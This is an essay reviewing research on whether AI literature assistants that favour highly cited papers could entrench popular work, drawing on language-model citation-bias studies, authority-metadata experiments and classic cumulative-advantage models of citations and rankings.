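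Their results also suggest that dropping citations doesn't guarantee variety. Neither of their two main re-ranking methods used citation counts. One compared embeddings, and the other had a language model argue for and against including each paper. Over the top 100 results, the embedding method scored higher on relevance (58 against 40), but the debate method scored higher on covering different topics without repetition (80 against 65). A developer who wants a broad reading list may have to aim for breadth directly.

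Both studies measure recall, which counts a paper only if somebody cited it, so a system could score perfectly and still miss every good paper that researchers have overlooked. Developers who tune their assistants on such tests don't learn from them whether the assistants can find neglected work.

### Citations as a training reward

A search tool that weighs citations only reorders existing papers, but Tong and colleagues used citations to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes research ideas. Their citation predictor, Scientific Judge, was used to reward those ideas. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, after the practice of training a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others (reinforcement learning).

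The larger version of the Judge improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy at predicting citations after training, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period, and the improvement held for papers published after the underlying model's release, so memory can't explain the gain. However, papers from 2025 had had little time to collect citations, so this test measures early attention more than lasting influence.

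Training also improved the Judge's predictions of measures other than citations. In pairs of papers from a major machine-learning conference, it picked the one with the higher peer-review score 76.8% of the time before training and 88.5% after. This supports the view that citations contain information about quality, or at least about what expert reviewers consider quality. But its accuracy at predicting online attention also rose, from 78.1% to 86.3%. The Judge may have learned to predict what the research community likes in general, which would include both good work and fashionable work.

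Tong and colleagues also tested whether the Judge was just recognising prestigious authors or popular topics, by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the Judge had learned more than author names and broad topics.

The Thinker's ideas compete in groups, with the Judge picking the winner of each pair. In a group of G ideas, each one earns:

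reward = wins / (G − 1)

Training then makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Since every comparison has one winner and one loser, the average reward in a group is always 0.5. With eight ideas, one that wins six of its seven comparisons gets 0.86 and becomes more likely, while one that wins two gets 0.29 and becomes less likely. This happens even if all eight ideas are excellent. Unusual ideas that the Judge expects to attract few citations would therefore become rarer during training, whatever their merits.

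Three other language models voted on which ideas had more potential impact. They picked the larger trained Thinker's idea over the untrained version's for 81.5% of starting papers, and for 83.0% of starting papers from later in 2025. Training also raised its average win rate against three strong general-purpose models from 30.3% to 54.2%.

Training on citations explains only part of the Thinker's improvement. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the Thinker still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, or 70.5% on the later papers. Learning from citations added about 8 to 12 percentage points. Nobody carried out the proposed research, and the evaluating models may share the Judge's preferences, so it is unknown whether the ideas were better science.

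The study also didn't measure whether the Thinker's ideas became more alike. All the starting papers were highly cited, which already tilts the Thinker towards popular topics. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers gain citations only late, and they leave recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

In one of their examples, the Judge reasoned about popularity without seeing any citation counts. It compared two papers published a week apart in July 2025, one on an algorithm for training language models and the other on generating training data. It listed "Citation Momentum" among its considerations and correctly chose the algorithm paper, on the grounds that optimisation methods last longer than data pipelines in a fast-moving field. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, but if it does here, the Judge was estimating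 a paper's future popularity from its type, and agent foundations papers could score poorly on such an estimate before anyone had read them.

A reward can represent one person's taste instead of the whole community's. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) tries to model the taste of individual scientists, and *TIGER* (2026) generates ideas tailored to a particular researcher. If alignment researchers used assistants like these, someone with unpopular interests could get more ideas that fit those interests instead of being steered back to the mainstream. The range of ideas would then depend on how much the researchers using the assistants differ from one another.

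## Whether language models favour well-known papers unprompted

If a language model has its own bias towards well-known papers, that bias could come from memory, since models may recall famous papers best. It could also come from visible signs of prestige, such as a venue's name, or from a learned preference for the kind of paper that gets cited. Researchers have tested these possibilities separately.

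### References from memory

The simplest test is to ask a model for references without letting it search. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the model the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers from leading journals in many fields. For each paper, they asked for as many relevant references as it actually had, which came to 274,951 in total.

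About 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of these, roughly 90% were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the references the human authors had chosen. The suggestions were about as close in subject to the original papers as the human references were, so GPT-4o wasn't just listing famous papers regardless of topic.

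This comparison counts only suggestions that exist, and a model is more likely to get a reference right if the paper is famous. GPT-4o may also have produced garbled references to obscure papers, which would not have been counted. Algaba and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by comparing the existing suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most cited actual references. The suggestions still had more citations.

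Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied why fame helps models recall papers. Models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data, and the title of a heavily cited paper appears in thousands of reference lists, blogs and course pages. Niimi used citation counts to estimate this repetition, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 by hand. Of these, 15 were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 didn't exist.

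Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), with a turning point at around 90 citations. From about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. These thresholds are rough because the sample was small, and they may not fit alignment research very well. If recall depends on repetition, a model could reproduce details of a widely discussed online essay with few formal citations, but would have difficulty doing so for a little-discussed paper on agent foundations.

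Models newer than GPT-4o show the same pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the real references they produced had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. The skew was strongest in two GPT-5 models and weakest in the two models that invented the most references. If the skew came only from famous papers being easier to get right, one would expect it to be strongest in the models that invented the most. More reliable models may make fewer mistakes partly because they stick to familiar papers.

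Human authors also cite papers that are better known than average, so it is fairer to compare the models' citations with theirs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this sentence by sentence in *Citing Less Critically*. They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025, all released after the models' training data ended. Six models then filled each gap, citing the same number of papers as the original.

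The papers the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors chose for the same kind of citation, with GPT-5.1 at 3.6 times. The gap was much smaller, and for two models reversed, when the sentence disagreed with the cited work. But the models were critical less often, in 11% to 17% of their citations compared with 19% of the authors'. This could matter in alignment, where researchers dispute one another's basic assumptions. A newcomer who reads a summary that leaves out some of the criticism may not learn that a popular method has serious critics.

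However, the human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while no model did so more than 1.6% of the time. A model can therefore recommend work from outside a close circle of colleagues while still steering readers towards famous papers.

All of this evidence comes from models working mostly from memory, whereas an assistant gives its model a list of real papers. In a side test, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, and its citations stayed about as uncritical as before. That result concerns tone and doesn't show whether search reduces the preference for popular papers.

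### The same paper with a different standing

To find out whether signs of prestige affect a model's choice, researchers have to change a paper's standing while leaving its content alone. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, did this in September 2026 with eight models and 250 computer science questions. For each question, a model saw ten papers and recommended one. Alongside the title and abstract, it saw authority metadata: the venue, the citation count, and the authors' affiliations and h-indices. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.)

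The team then swapped the metadata of high-standing and low-standing papers and asked the models again. In one example, they swapped the details of a major-conference paper with 767 citations and a minor-venue paper with 60. The titles and abstracts stayed the same, but 39.2% of recommendations changed overall. The rate was 22% to 27% for three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and 33% to 63% for five small open models.

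The 39.2% includes some random variation, because the models ran on their default settings, under which the same question can get different answers. In a second part of the experiment, Jinadu and colleagues gave inflated metadata to middle-ranking papers, and only 21.7% of recommendations changed, with 12% to 16% changing for the three commercial models. Random variation should be about the same in both parts, so these figures are a rough upper limit on it. For the commercial models, the swap must therefore have caused at least 10 to 13 percentage points of the changes.

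The part of the experiment in which Jinadu and colleagues inflated the metadata gives little sign that models favour high citation counts as such. The models picked the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance, and the three commercial models picked them slightly less often than chance. Of the recommendations that changed, 68.2% went to a paper of higher overall standing, but this fell to 51.4%, statistically no different from chance, when the team measured standing by citation count alone.

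The result of the swap is more confusing at first, since only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper of higher standing. Jinadu and colleagues think the swap scattered the models' choices across the list. The effect on the top papers is clearer. They made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real metadata, but only 32.5% after the swap. The swap removed nearly all of their advantage, and random variation can't explain the drop because it was present both times.

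To see which labels mattered most, the team showed three small models ten copies of the same paper, each with different metadata. Venue had the largest weight (0.35 out of 1), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), the highest h-index among them (0.19), the paper's own citation count (0.14) and affiliation (0.03). Because h-indices are calculated from citations, a developer who hid a paper's citation count but left the h-indices visible would still give the model most of the citation information. The weights may differ for larger models, and the metadata explained only a small part of even these models' choices.

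The importance of venue would probably disadvantage alignment work that appears only as a preprint or an online essay. However, the swap changed only 27.3% of recommendations on alignment, the second-lowest rate among the 25 topics in the main experiment. This is mildly reassuring, although it rests on ten questions. One of them asked how training on human feedback, the mainstream approach, improves alignment.

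### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues also tried two debiasing prompts. In the mild one, they asked the model to judge papers only on technical merit and relevance, and to ignore fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. In the strong one, they told it to ignore every sign of prestige, including the venue, and judge from the abstract alone. The 39.2% above is the average over these two prompts and a neutral one.

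| Instruction | Explanations that mention authority | Recommendations that changed after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The prompts cut the models' mentions of authority much more than they cut authority's influence on the models' choices. Random variation in those choices, which no prompt can remove, makes this gap look larger than it is. But even if all of the changes after inflating the metadata were random, which is the most generous assumption, the strong prompt would have cut the effect of the swap by a little over half, while it cut mentions of authority by three quarters. A developer who checked only the models' explanations would still overestimate how well the prompt had worked.

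The mild prompt raised the rate of change by 2 to 5 percentage points for the three commercial models. The increase is statistically significant only when the three are taken together. The mild prompt may have performed poorly because it didn't mention venue, the label with the most weight in the test on small models.

### Choosing without any sign of standing

A developer could instead hide the metadata. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026), using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented author names, random years, and no venues or citation counts. Each of 120 prompts showed 30 randomly chosen papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them.

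Some papers will get more citations than others even if a model picks at random, so Alemohammad and colleagues compared the results with a random baseline. For each prompt, they drew the same number of citations at random from the same 30 papers. Each paper appears in about 30 prompts and has about a one in three chance of being cited in each, so it should collect around ten citations, with some papers getting more by luck. In the baseline, the most-cited tenth of the papers received 15.6% of all citations. For the eleven models, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the top tenth received between 23.3% and 30.2%.

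Each model also left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers completely uncited. In the baseline, a paper has a 25% chance of appearing in a given prompt and then a one in three chance of being cited, so the chance that it goes uncited in all 120 prompts is about:

(1 − 0.25 × 1/3)^120 ≈ 0.00003

Bad luck therefore can't explain why a model never cites 20 of the papers. It must have a stable preference against them.

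This result depended on the cap of ten citations. Without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their citations were no more concentrated than expected by chance. Research assistants also have to choose, because only a few passages reach the final answer, but a longer list of citations should weaken the effect.

The models also mostly agreed with each other. The average correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.7, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. In 19% of the cases where a paper appeared in a prompt, none of the eleven models cited it.

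These preferences depended on what the abstracts were about. When other models reworded every title and abstract, GPT-5 mini still favoured the same papers. When the team moved a title and abstract to a different author name and place in the list, the citation rate moved with the text. The models tended to favour papers on central methods, such as getting the small model to mimic the large one's internal features, over applications such as 3D object detection.

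Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether this is a preference for well-known papers. The models may have absorbed the field's citation habits during training, or they may judge what makes a paper citable in similar ways. All 120 papers in the sample had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded very famous and very obscure ones. The experiment shows that different models narrow a literature in the same way, but not that they favour well-known papers. Fame is still a plausible part of the explanation, because Tong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could usually tell from titles, abstracts and dates which of two papers had more citations.

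It is also hard to predict which alignment research would benefit. A preference for central methods might favour post-training, but the models also gave a small advantage to theoretical papers, which might help agent foundations. The agreement between models is more likely to extend to alignment research than their specific preferences are, so if one assistant's model tends to skip a certain kind of alignment paper, the others will probably skip it too.

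### Would experts choose the same papers?

To test whether the models were simply good at recognising which papers belong in a review, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the prompts to eight researchers who knew the subject, with the same papers and the same limit. The tenth of papers the experts cited most received 18.9% of their citations, close to the 18.7% expected by chance. (The chance figure is higher here because luck matters more with fewer prompts.) On the same prompts, the tenth that each model cited most received between 24.5% and 31.9%.

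The experts only had to pick papers, while the models had to write a review. The team therefore reran the models with instructions to return just a list. The top tenth still received 22.9% to 34.5%, so writing the review did not cause the models' concentration on those papers.

The human data are weaker. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so this is largely a comparison between eleven models and one person. Pooling people with different tastes can also hide their individual preferences, although the main expert's choices alone were at chance level. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the experts could have had a shared preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's without the study detecting it.

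Choices this close to random may also mean that the experts didn't think very hard, since every paper was on the right subject and nothing depended on the answer. A review of knowledge distillation probably should favour papers on its main methods over one on 3D object detection, so random selection isn't ideal either. The models' selections may well have been more useful to an individual reader, but giving thousands of readers the same selection would be a problem.

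### When models read papers written by models

Automated research agents will increasingly read one another's work, and Alemohammad and colleagues simulated a simple version of this with eight of the models. After each round of 120 prompts, the papers a model had written were added to the pool it chose from in the next round. By the twelfth round, the pool held 1,440 papers, including the 120 real ones. The prompts still showed papers at random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again.

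When the models saw a real paper, they cited it 33% of the time in the first round and 63% of the time in the last. With random choice, the rate would have stayed near 32%. The real papers' share of all citations still fell from 100% to 15.6%, because by the last round they made up only about 8% of the papers in a prompt.

Competition explains part of the rise. If a model prefers real papers, a real paper competes mainly with other real papers, and it meets fewer of them as the pool fills up with generated ones. Consistent with this, the same real paper did worse within a single round in prompts that happened to include more real papers, by about 3 percentage points per extra real paper for the model with the strongest effect. But the later generated papers also received fewer citations than the earlier ones, possibly because they were worse, so competition may not account for the whole rise.

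The models agreed much less about generated papers (a correlation of 0.20 between models) than about real ones (0.68). If this held for alignment, agents would have similar favourites among the papers people have already written, but would differ more in which new papers by other agents they paid attention to.

### Mixing models and hiding citation counts

Using several models does little to reduce excess concentration when they share most of their preferences, because averaging cancels out only the quirks particular to each model. By the same formula as for correlated human judgements, eleven models with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, so an equal mixture should keep about 73% of the excess concentration. Alemohammad and colleagues measured 72%. Adding more models would barely lower this figure.

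Unequal weights do somewhat better. The team searched for the best mixture on half of the prompts, and it left 55% of the excess when tested on the other half. But this mixture used only the three least concentrated of the eleven models, and the best single model left 60%, so mixing added little to choosing that model. A researcher who checks one assistant's reading list against another's may therefore be getting a less independent second opinion than it seems, unless the two assistants search different collections.

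More capable models may not solve the problem. The commercial models in Jinadu and colleagues' experiment were less affected by labels than the small open ones. In the experiment without labels, however, the four lightest and oldest models came closest to choosing at random, and the stronger models' choices were generally more concentrated. Neither study included the strongest models now available.

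Removing citation counts from a ranker would take away one direct advantage for popular papers, but it would not by itself stop the narrowing. The model could still respond to venues and h-indices if it saw them, and to abstracts if it didn't. Giving every paper an equal chance of being retrieved wouldn't be enough, because Alemohammad and colleagues had already done that. Their results come from general-purpose models working on a single topic, and the specialised re-rankers in some assistants may have different preferences. Developers could also reserve a few places in each list for papers the models tend to skip, but this is untested.

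## Whether ranking by popularity creates popularity

The entrenchment argument holds only if placing a paper high in a reading list causes it to be cited more. Simple models show how large this effect could become, and experiments with songs, mailing lists and prizes give some idea of its size in practice. None of the experiments involved an AI research assistant or alignment papers.

### Success that breeds success

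In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates to study how scientists get credit. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown scientists too little, for joint work and for discoveries that several people make independently. Merton named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more.

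Merton thought that the growth of the literature made the effect stronger. One study he cites found that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers therefore looked for cues, and in another study the authors' identity accounted for 15% to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read. A well-known name helps a discovery spread quickly, and a discovery that nobody notices does nothing for science. But the effect also reinforces itself, because readers who expect a paper to be important read it more carefully and get more out of it. In one of Merton's examples, a committee turned down a paper that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that the author was the physicist Lord Rayleigh.

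Merton used the term "cumulative advantage" for a related process, in which successful universities attract more money and better students. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned the idea into a mathematical model of citations. In Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. Price counts publication as a first citation, because otherwise an uncited paper would have no chance of ever being cited.

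In the simplest version of the model, a paper with n citations has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of getting another, and if it fails to get one, it is never cited again. Half of all papers are never cited, and a share of 1/(n + 1) get at least n citations. One paper in ten gets at least 9, and one in a hundred gets at least 99. All papers in this model are identical, so the inequality comes entirely from luck. Price showed that a more general version produces the same kind of skewed distribution as real citation data. So if a few alignment papers have most of the citations, that alone is poor evidence that they are much better than the rest.

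### Two equally good papers

Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its current share. This is the Pólya urn, a classic probability model that Price also describes. The chance that the first paper gets exactly k of the next N citations is:

[N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × [k! (N − k)! / (N + 1)!] = 1 / (N + 1)

The first bracket counts the orders in which the citations could arrive, and the second is the probability of any one of those orders. Their product doesn't depend on k, so every split is equally likely. After 100 new citations, 100 to 0 is as probable as 50 to 50. In the long run, the first paper's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so in a fifth of runs one paper ends up with more than 90% of the citations.

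The shares also settle down, because once the two papers have several hundred citations between them, one more barely changes the proportions. Someone looking at the counts could easily mistake the steady lead for a difference in merit.

Real papers differ in quality, so suppose that paper A is slightly better than paper B, and that researchers are 10% more likely to cite A when both have the same number of citations. If researchers chose independently, B would be ahead after 1,000 citations only about 6% of the time. With cumulative advantage, B is ahead about a third of the time. A eventually wins, but that can take far more citations than most papers ever get. Alignment is a small field in which many papers have only a handful of citations, so early luck could matter a good deal.

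### When the leader takes nearly everything

So far attention has risen in proportion to citations. It could also rise faster, for example if readers look only at the top few results. Suppose each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the square of its count. The probability that paper A gets every new citation, forever, is:

1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.27

The same is true of B, so in 54% of runs one of two equally good papers never gets another citation. In the other runs, one paper still gets every new citation from some point on. This happens with any exponent above 1, though it can take much longer when the exponent is close to 1.

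Search could plausibly push the exponent above 1. In *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) analyzed search logs and found that the chance of a click fell with a result's rank r as r^−1.63, a finding cited by Haque and Ginsparg (2009). At that rate, the second result gets about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth gets about 2% as many. Fortunato and colleagues calculated that if popularity determined rank and everyone found pages through search, visits would rise roughly as popularity to the power of 1.8.

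An AI research assistant also has a cutoff, below which a paper gets no attention. How much this matters depends on how everyone else chooses what to cite. Suppose two equally relevant papers have 60 and 40 citations, and the assistant has room for only one and always takes the more cited. Suppose also that a fifth of new citations come from people who rely on the assistant. The table shows the expected share of citations for the paper that started with 40, once the two papers' combined total has grown from 100 to 1,000.

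| How the other citers choose | No assistant | A fifth of citations through the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to existing citations | 40% | 25% |
| Independently, each paper equally often | 49% | 40% |

If the other citers choose independently, the assistant keeps the trailing paper from catching up, but the paper's share of citations stays at 40%. If they also follow citation counts, its share keeps shrinking, to about 16% by 10,000 citations, and approaches zero. The share falls in proportion to the total number of citations raised to the power of −0.2, where 0.2 is the fraction of citations that comes through the assistant. A modest ranking effect is therefore much more dangerous in a field whose researchers already cite what others cite.

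### An experiment with parallel worlds

Nobody can rerun a field's history to see which papers would have become famous with different early luck, but researchers can run this kind of experiment with songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

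The experiment ran twice. Each time, about 1,400 participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and could also see how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. Downloads in the group without counts measured how appealing each song was, and comparing the eight worlds showed how differently the same songs could fare.

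In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a grid, in random order. Showing the download counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds, as measured by the Gini coefficient. This coefficient is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. Showing the counts also made success less predictable, since a song's market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts.

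In the second experiment, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column ordered only by downloads, with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability both rose further. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any outcome.

The comparison between the two experiments is less controlled than the comparison within each. Besides sorting the songs, Salganik and colleagues changed the layout from a grid to a column, and the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74% because they recruited from different parts of the same website. They doubt that the change in recruitment mattered much, but the extra inequality can't be attributed entirely to sorting.

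Participants also had little reason to explore. The median participant listened to one song, and a bad choice wasted only a few minutes. Building on a bad paper wastes months of a researcher's time, so researchers have more reason to check a paper first. But checking corrects the ranking only if it gives a clear answer, and alignment researchers often disagree about what a good result would look like.

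In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the true popularity ranking of songs and let participants continue from there. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered. If papers behave the same way, popularity ranking would do the most harm to work that is good but not outstanding, which probably includes most useful alignment papers.

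### The order of new papers

Better evidence for papers comes from mailing lists that announced new research in an order unrelated, or nearly unrelated, to its quality. The preprint server arXiv sends researchers a daily list of new papers in their field. In the early 2000s, the list ran roughly in order of submission, starting just after a 4 p.m. US Eastern deadline. Some authors submitted minutes after the deadline to get to the top, while others landed there by accident.

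Haque and Ginsparg used submission times to separate the two groups. They looked at papers from 2002 to 2004 and their citations through 2008. The table compares the papers that came first by accident with papers lower down the list.

| Field | Extra early downloads (median) | Extra citations (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astrophysics | 53% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 44% | 38% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 46% | 71% |

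These effects are large for a list that most readers saw for one day, though in absolute terms they are only a few citations, for example 11 instead of 8 in high-energy theory. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the additional readers produce a few early citations, which lead to more, as in Price's model.

Papers whose authors aimed for the top did better still. In astrophysics, papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers whose authors seemed indifferent to position. Position explains only part of this gap, so authors apparently had a good sense of which of their papers deserved promotion. This selection accounted for most of the advantage of papers at the top, and a study that ignored it would have greatly overstated the effect of rank.

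Accidental first place isn't quite random either, because submission times vary with time zones. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers in the middle of the list came disproportionately from Asia, and that Asian papers had fewer citations overall. Among North American papers in high-energy theory, the median citation count was 12 for accidental first place and 11 for the middle, so the effect nearly vanished. For European papers, the medians were 12 and 8, and in phenomenology both regions showed a large gap. Papers at the end of the list also did better than those in the middle.

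Economists have found a similar effect. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, emails a weekly list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The list's order used to depend on when each paper was ready for distribution. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) reports that the paper at the top got about 30% more views, downloads and citations. The advantage was larger in longer lists and smaller in summer, when economists are less busy. This suggests that busy readers skim the list and notice mainly its beginning and end.

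Another economics mailing service is closer to an AI research assistant. Its algorithm predicts each new paper's popularity from past data and the paper's title and abstract, then lists the papers with the highest predictions first. Human editors then adjust the order. Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018), in *Being in the Right Place*, replaced this order with a random one and tracked what subscribers downloaded. The advantage of first place shrank but remained highly significant. The usual advantage therefore came partly from the ranking putting attractive papers first and partly from the position itself.

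Harris and colleagues reject the idea that the effect came mainly from readers trusting the list to put the best papers first. The last paper got more downloads than the one above it, but readers who trusted the order would have liked the last paper least. If they are right, telling people that a list is in random order wouldn't remove the effect.

All of these readers were specialists looking at work in their own field, so expertise doesn't protect people from position effects. Alignment researchers are probably susceptible too, at least when they skim a long list. However, the lists showed every paper to everyone, and a summary that omits a paper should affect it more than a low place in an email would.

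### Attention that brings few citations

Extra attention does not always bring extra citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a randomised trial in which eleven journals made some articles free to read. Those articles got more downloads, but a year later they had no more citations than the others. This may be because most people who write papers in a field already have access to its journals, so the new readers wouldn't have cited the articles anyway.

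Promotion on social media had a similar result in *Controlled Experiment Finds No Detectable Citation Bump from Twitter Promotion* (2024). Branch and colleagues, scientists with large Twitter followings, repeatedly took five articles from the same journal and month, tweeted about one chosen at random and left the other four as controls. Immediately afterwards, the 110 promoted articles got 2.6 to 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls. Three years later they had 7% to 12% more citations, a difference that chance could easily explain, though the trial can't rule out a modest effect. A smaller randomised trial in heart and chest surgery, by Luc and colleagues (2021), did find a clear increase in citations after one year.

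The audience may explain much of the difference between these trials and the mailing lists. A daily list in high-energy theory reaches the few thousand people most likely to write the field's next papers, whereas a tweet about biology reaches many people who will never write a biology paper. An AI research assistant is more like the mailing list, because people often use it while deciding what to cite. It could therefore affect citations more than a tweet does, even if fewer people see the result.

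Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, tested whether prestige alone brings citations. They studied scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious position in the life sciences. They counted only citations to papers these scientists had published before the appointment, so its funding could not have improved the papers. They matched each paper with a very similar one, on the same citation trend, by a close contender who was not appointed.

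After the appointment, the winners' old papers gained citations relative to their matches, but the effect was small and short-lived. It looked much larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled only for the quality of the scientist and not for the quality of each paper. Many studies of cumulative advantage control for less, so they may exaggerate the effect.

The effect was larger where quality was harder to judge, as with papers in low-impact journals, papers in novel areas of science, and scientists who were less well known before the prize. Quality is also harder to judge in alignment than in most fields, since the field is new and much of its work appears outside journals. The average effect in the life sciences may therefore underestimate the effect in alignment. But the comparison with ranking is loose, because a prize changes the author's reputation and not the paper's place in a list.

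### Why specific questions weaken the effect

Fortunato and colleagues tested the fear that search engines make popular websites ever more dominant. Their calculation had suggested that visits would rise much faster than popularity. In real traffic, visits rose less than proportionally with popularity, and popular sites received far fewer visits than calculated.

They explain this by the variety of what people search for. A page that ranks millionth overall can still come first for a query that only ten pages match. Popular pages dominate general queries, but many queries are specific, and these spread traffic to pages that few people would otherwise have found. Someone who asks an assistant for "important papers on AI alignment" will see the famous ones, but someone who asks how corrigibility might fail in an agent that can copy itself may get a paper with three citations, because hardly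 any others address the question.

Assistants may strengthen this effect by splitting a question into several narrower ones. However, Fortunato and colleagues studied web search, where a specific query matches few pages. Embedding search returns the closest passages it has, no matter how specific the question is. If the ranker counts citations, loosely related but better-known papers can therefore still push the three-citation paper below the cutoff. Specific questions help most when the ranker scores a paper that answers them well above papers that don't.

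This protection also depends on knowing what to search for. An experienced researcher can search for a neglected idea by name, but a newcomer usually starts with a broad question, where popularity matters most.

### When popularity helps good work rise

Popularity ranking can also promote quality, as its defenders want. In *How Algorithmic Popularity Bias Hinders or Promotes Quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) simulated a market in which each item has a fixed quality and people choose partly by quality and partly by a popularity ranking. They varied how far down the ranking people look.

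Popularity helped the best items reach the top only when the effort needed to explore fell within a narrow range. When exploring takes a lot of effort, people look only at the first few items, and early luck determines which those are. When it takes very little, people spread their choices so widely that following the ranking adds little except noise. Within the narrow range, enough people look further down for good items to get noticed, and the ranking then makes those items more visible to others.

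Nobody has measured where alignment researchers fall in this range, but agreement between readers is a warning sign. If thousands of people take the top ten papers from similar assistants, the field behaves as if exploring further were very difficult, even when each search is quick and free. The ranking would then contain little information from anyone who had looked further down the list.

### Ranking with some randomness

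One remedy is to put a few papers in the list at random. After Feenberg and colleagues published their first results in 2015, NBER randomized the whole list. According to the announcement reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Random Publications* (2015), it would draw a new order for each recipient's email, so that each paper came first for roughly the same number of people. Readers presumably still favoured whatever they saw first, but that paper now varied from reader to reader.

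Readers lost almost nothing from this change, because the old order hadn't reflected quality. On arXiv, a random order would have had a drawback. Haque and Ginsparg report that some users proposed one, while others objected that readers benefit when authors push their better papers to the top. Haque and Ginsparg prefer personalised lists, which would prevent a single order from influencing a whole field.

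Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) worked out a compromise for web search in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. A new page has no visits, so it ranks low and nobody visits it, however good it is. In their method, the search engine keeps a separate pool of unvisited pages. It fills each place in the results from the ordinary ranking most of the time, but with a small probability it uses a random page from the pool instead. They recommend about 10% randomness, starting at the first place, or at the second to protect the top result.

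In models and simulations, adding a small amount of randomness to the ranking improved results over time, because users discovered good new pages sooner and those pages then rose on their own merits. Too much randomness cancelled the benefit. The method was also tested on a website of jokes and quotations, where volunteers voted on whether each item was funny. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher with some randomness than without.

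In a hypothetical literature search with 10% randomness, a list of ten papers contains about one random choice. If that paper is on average half as useful as the one it replaces, each reader loses about 5% of the list's value. If the pool holds 500 relevant but uncited papers, 5,000 searches will show each about ten times. That is enough for an interested researcher to notice a good one, provided the random paper isn't always at the bottom. Fortunato and colleagues' estimated click rates imply that the first place gets about 43 times as many clicks as the tenth.

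Including a random paper gives readers a slightly worse list today so that the field gets a better ranking later, and most of those readers are not the ones who benefit. A company that competes on the quality of individual answers has little reason to accept that trade, although it could show the random paper separately, with a label, and let readers skip it.

In an AI research assistant, the model that writes the summary may consistently skip papers like the randomly chosen one. A developer would have to either require the model to discuss that paper or show it outside the summary.

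The effort required of readers also depends heavily on the share of uncited papers worth reading. If that share is one in five, readers go through an average of four weak papers for each good one. If a large influx of generated papers lowers it to one in a hundred, they go through an average of 99.

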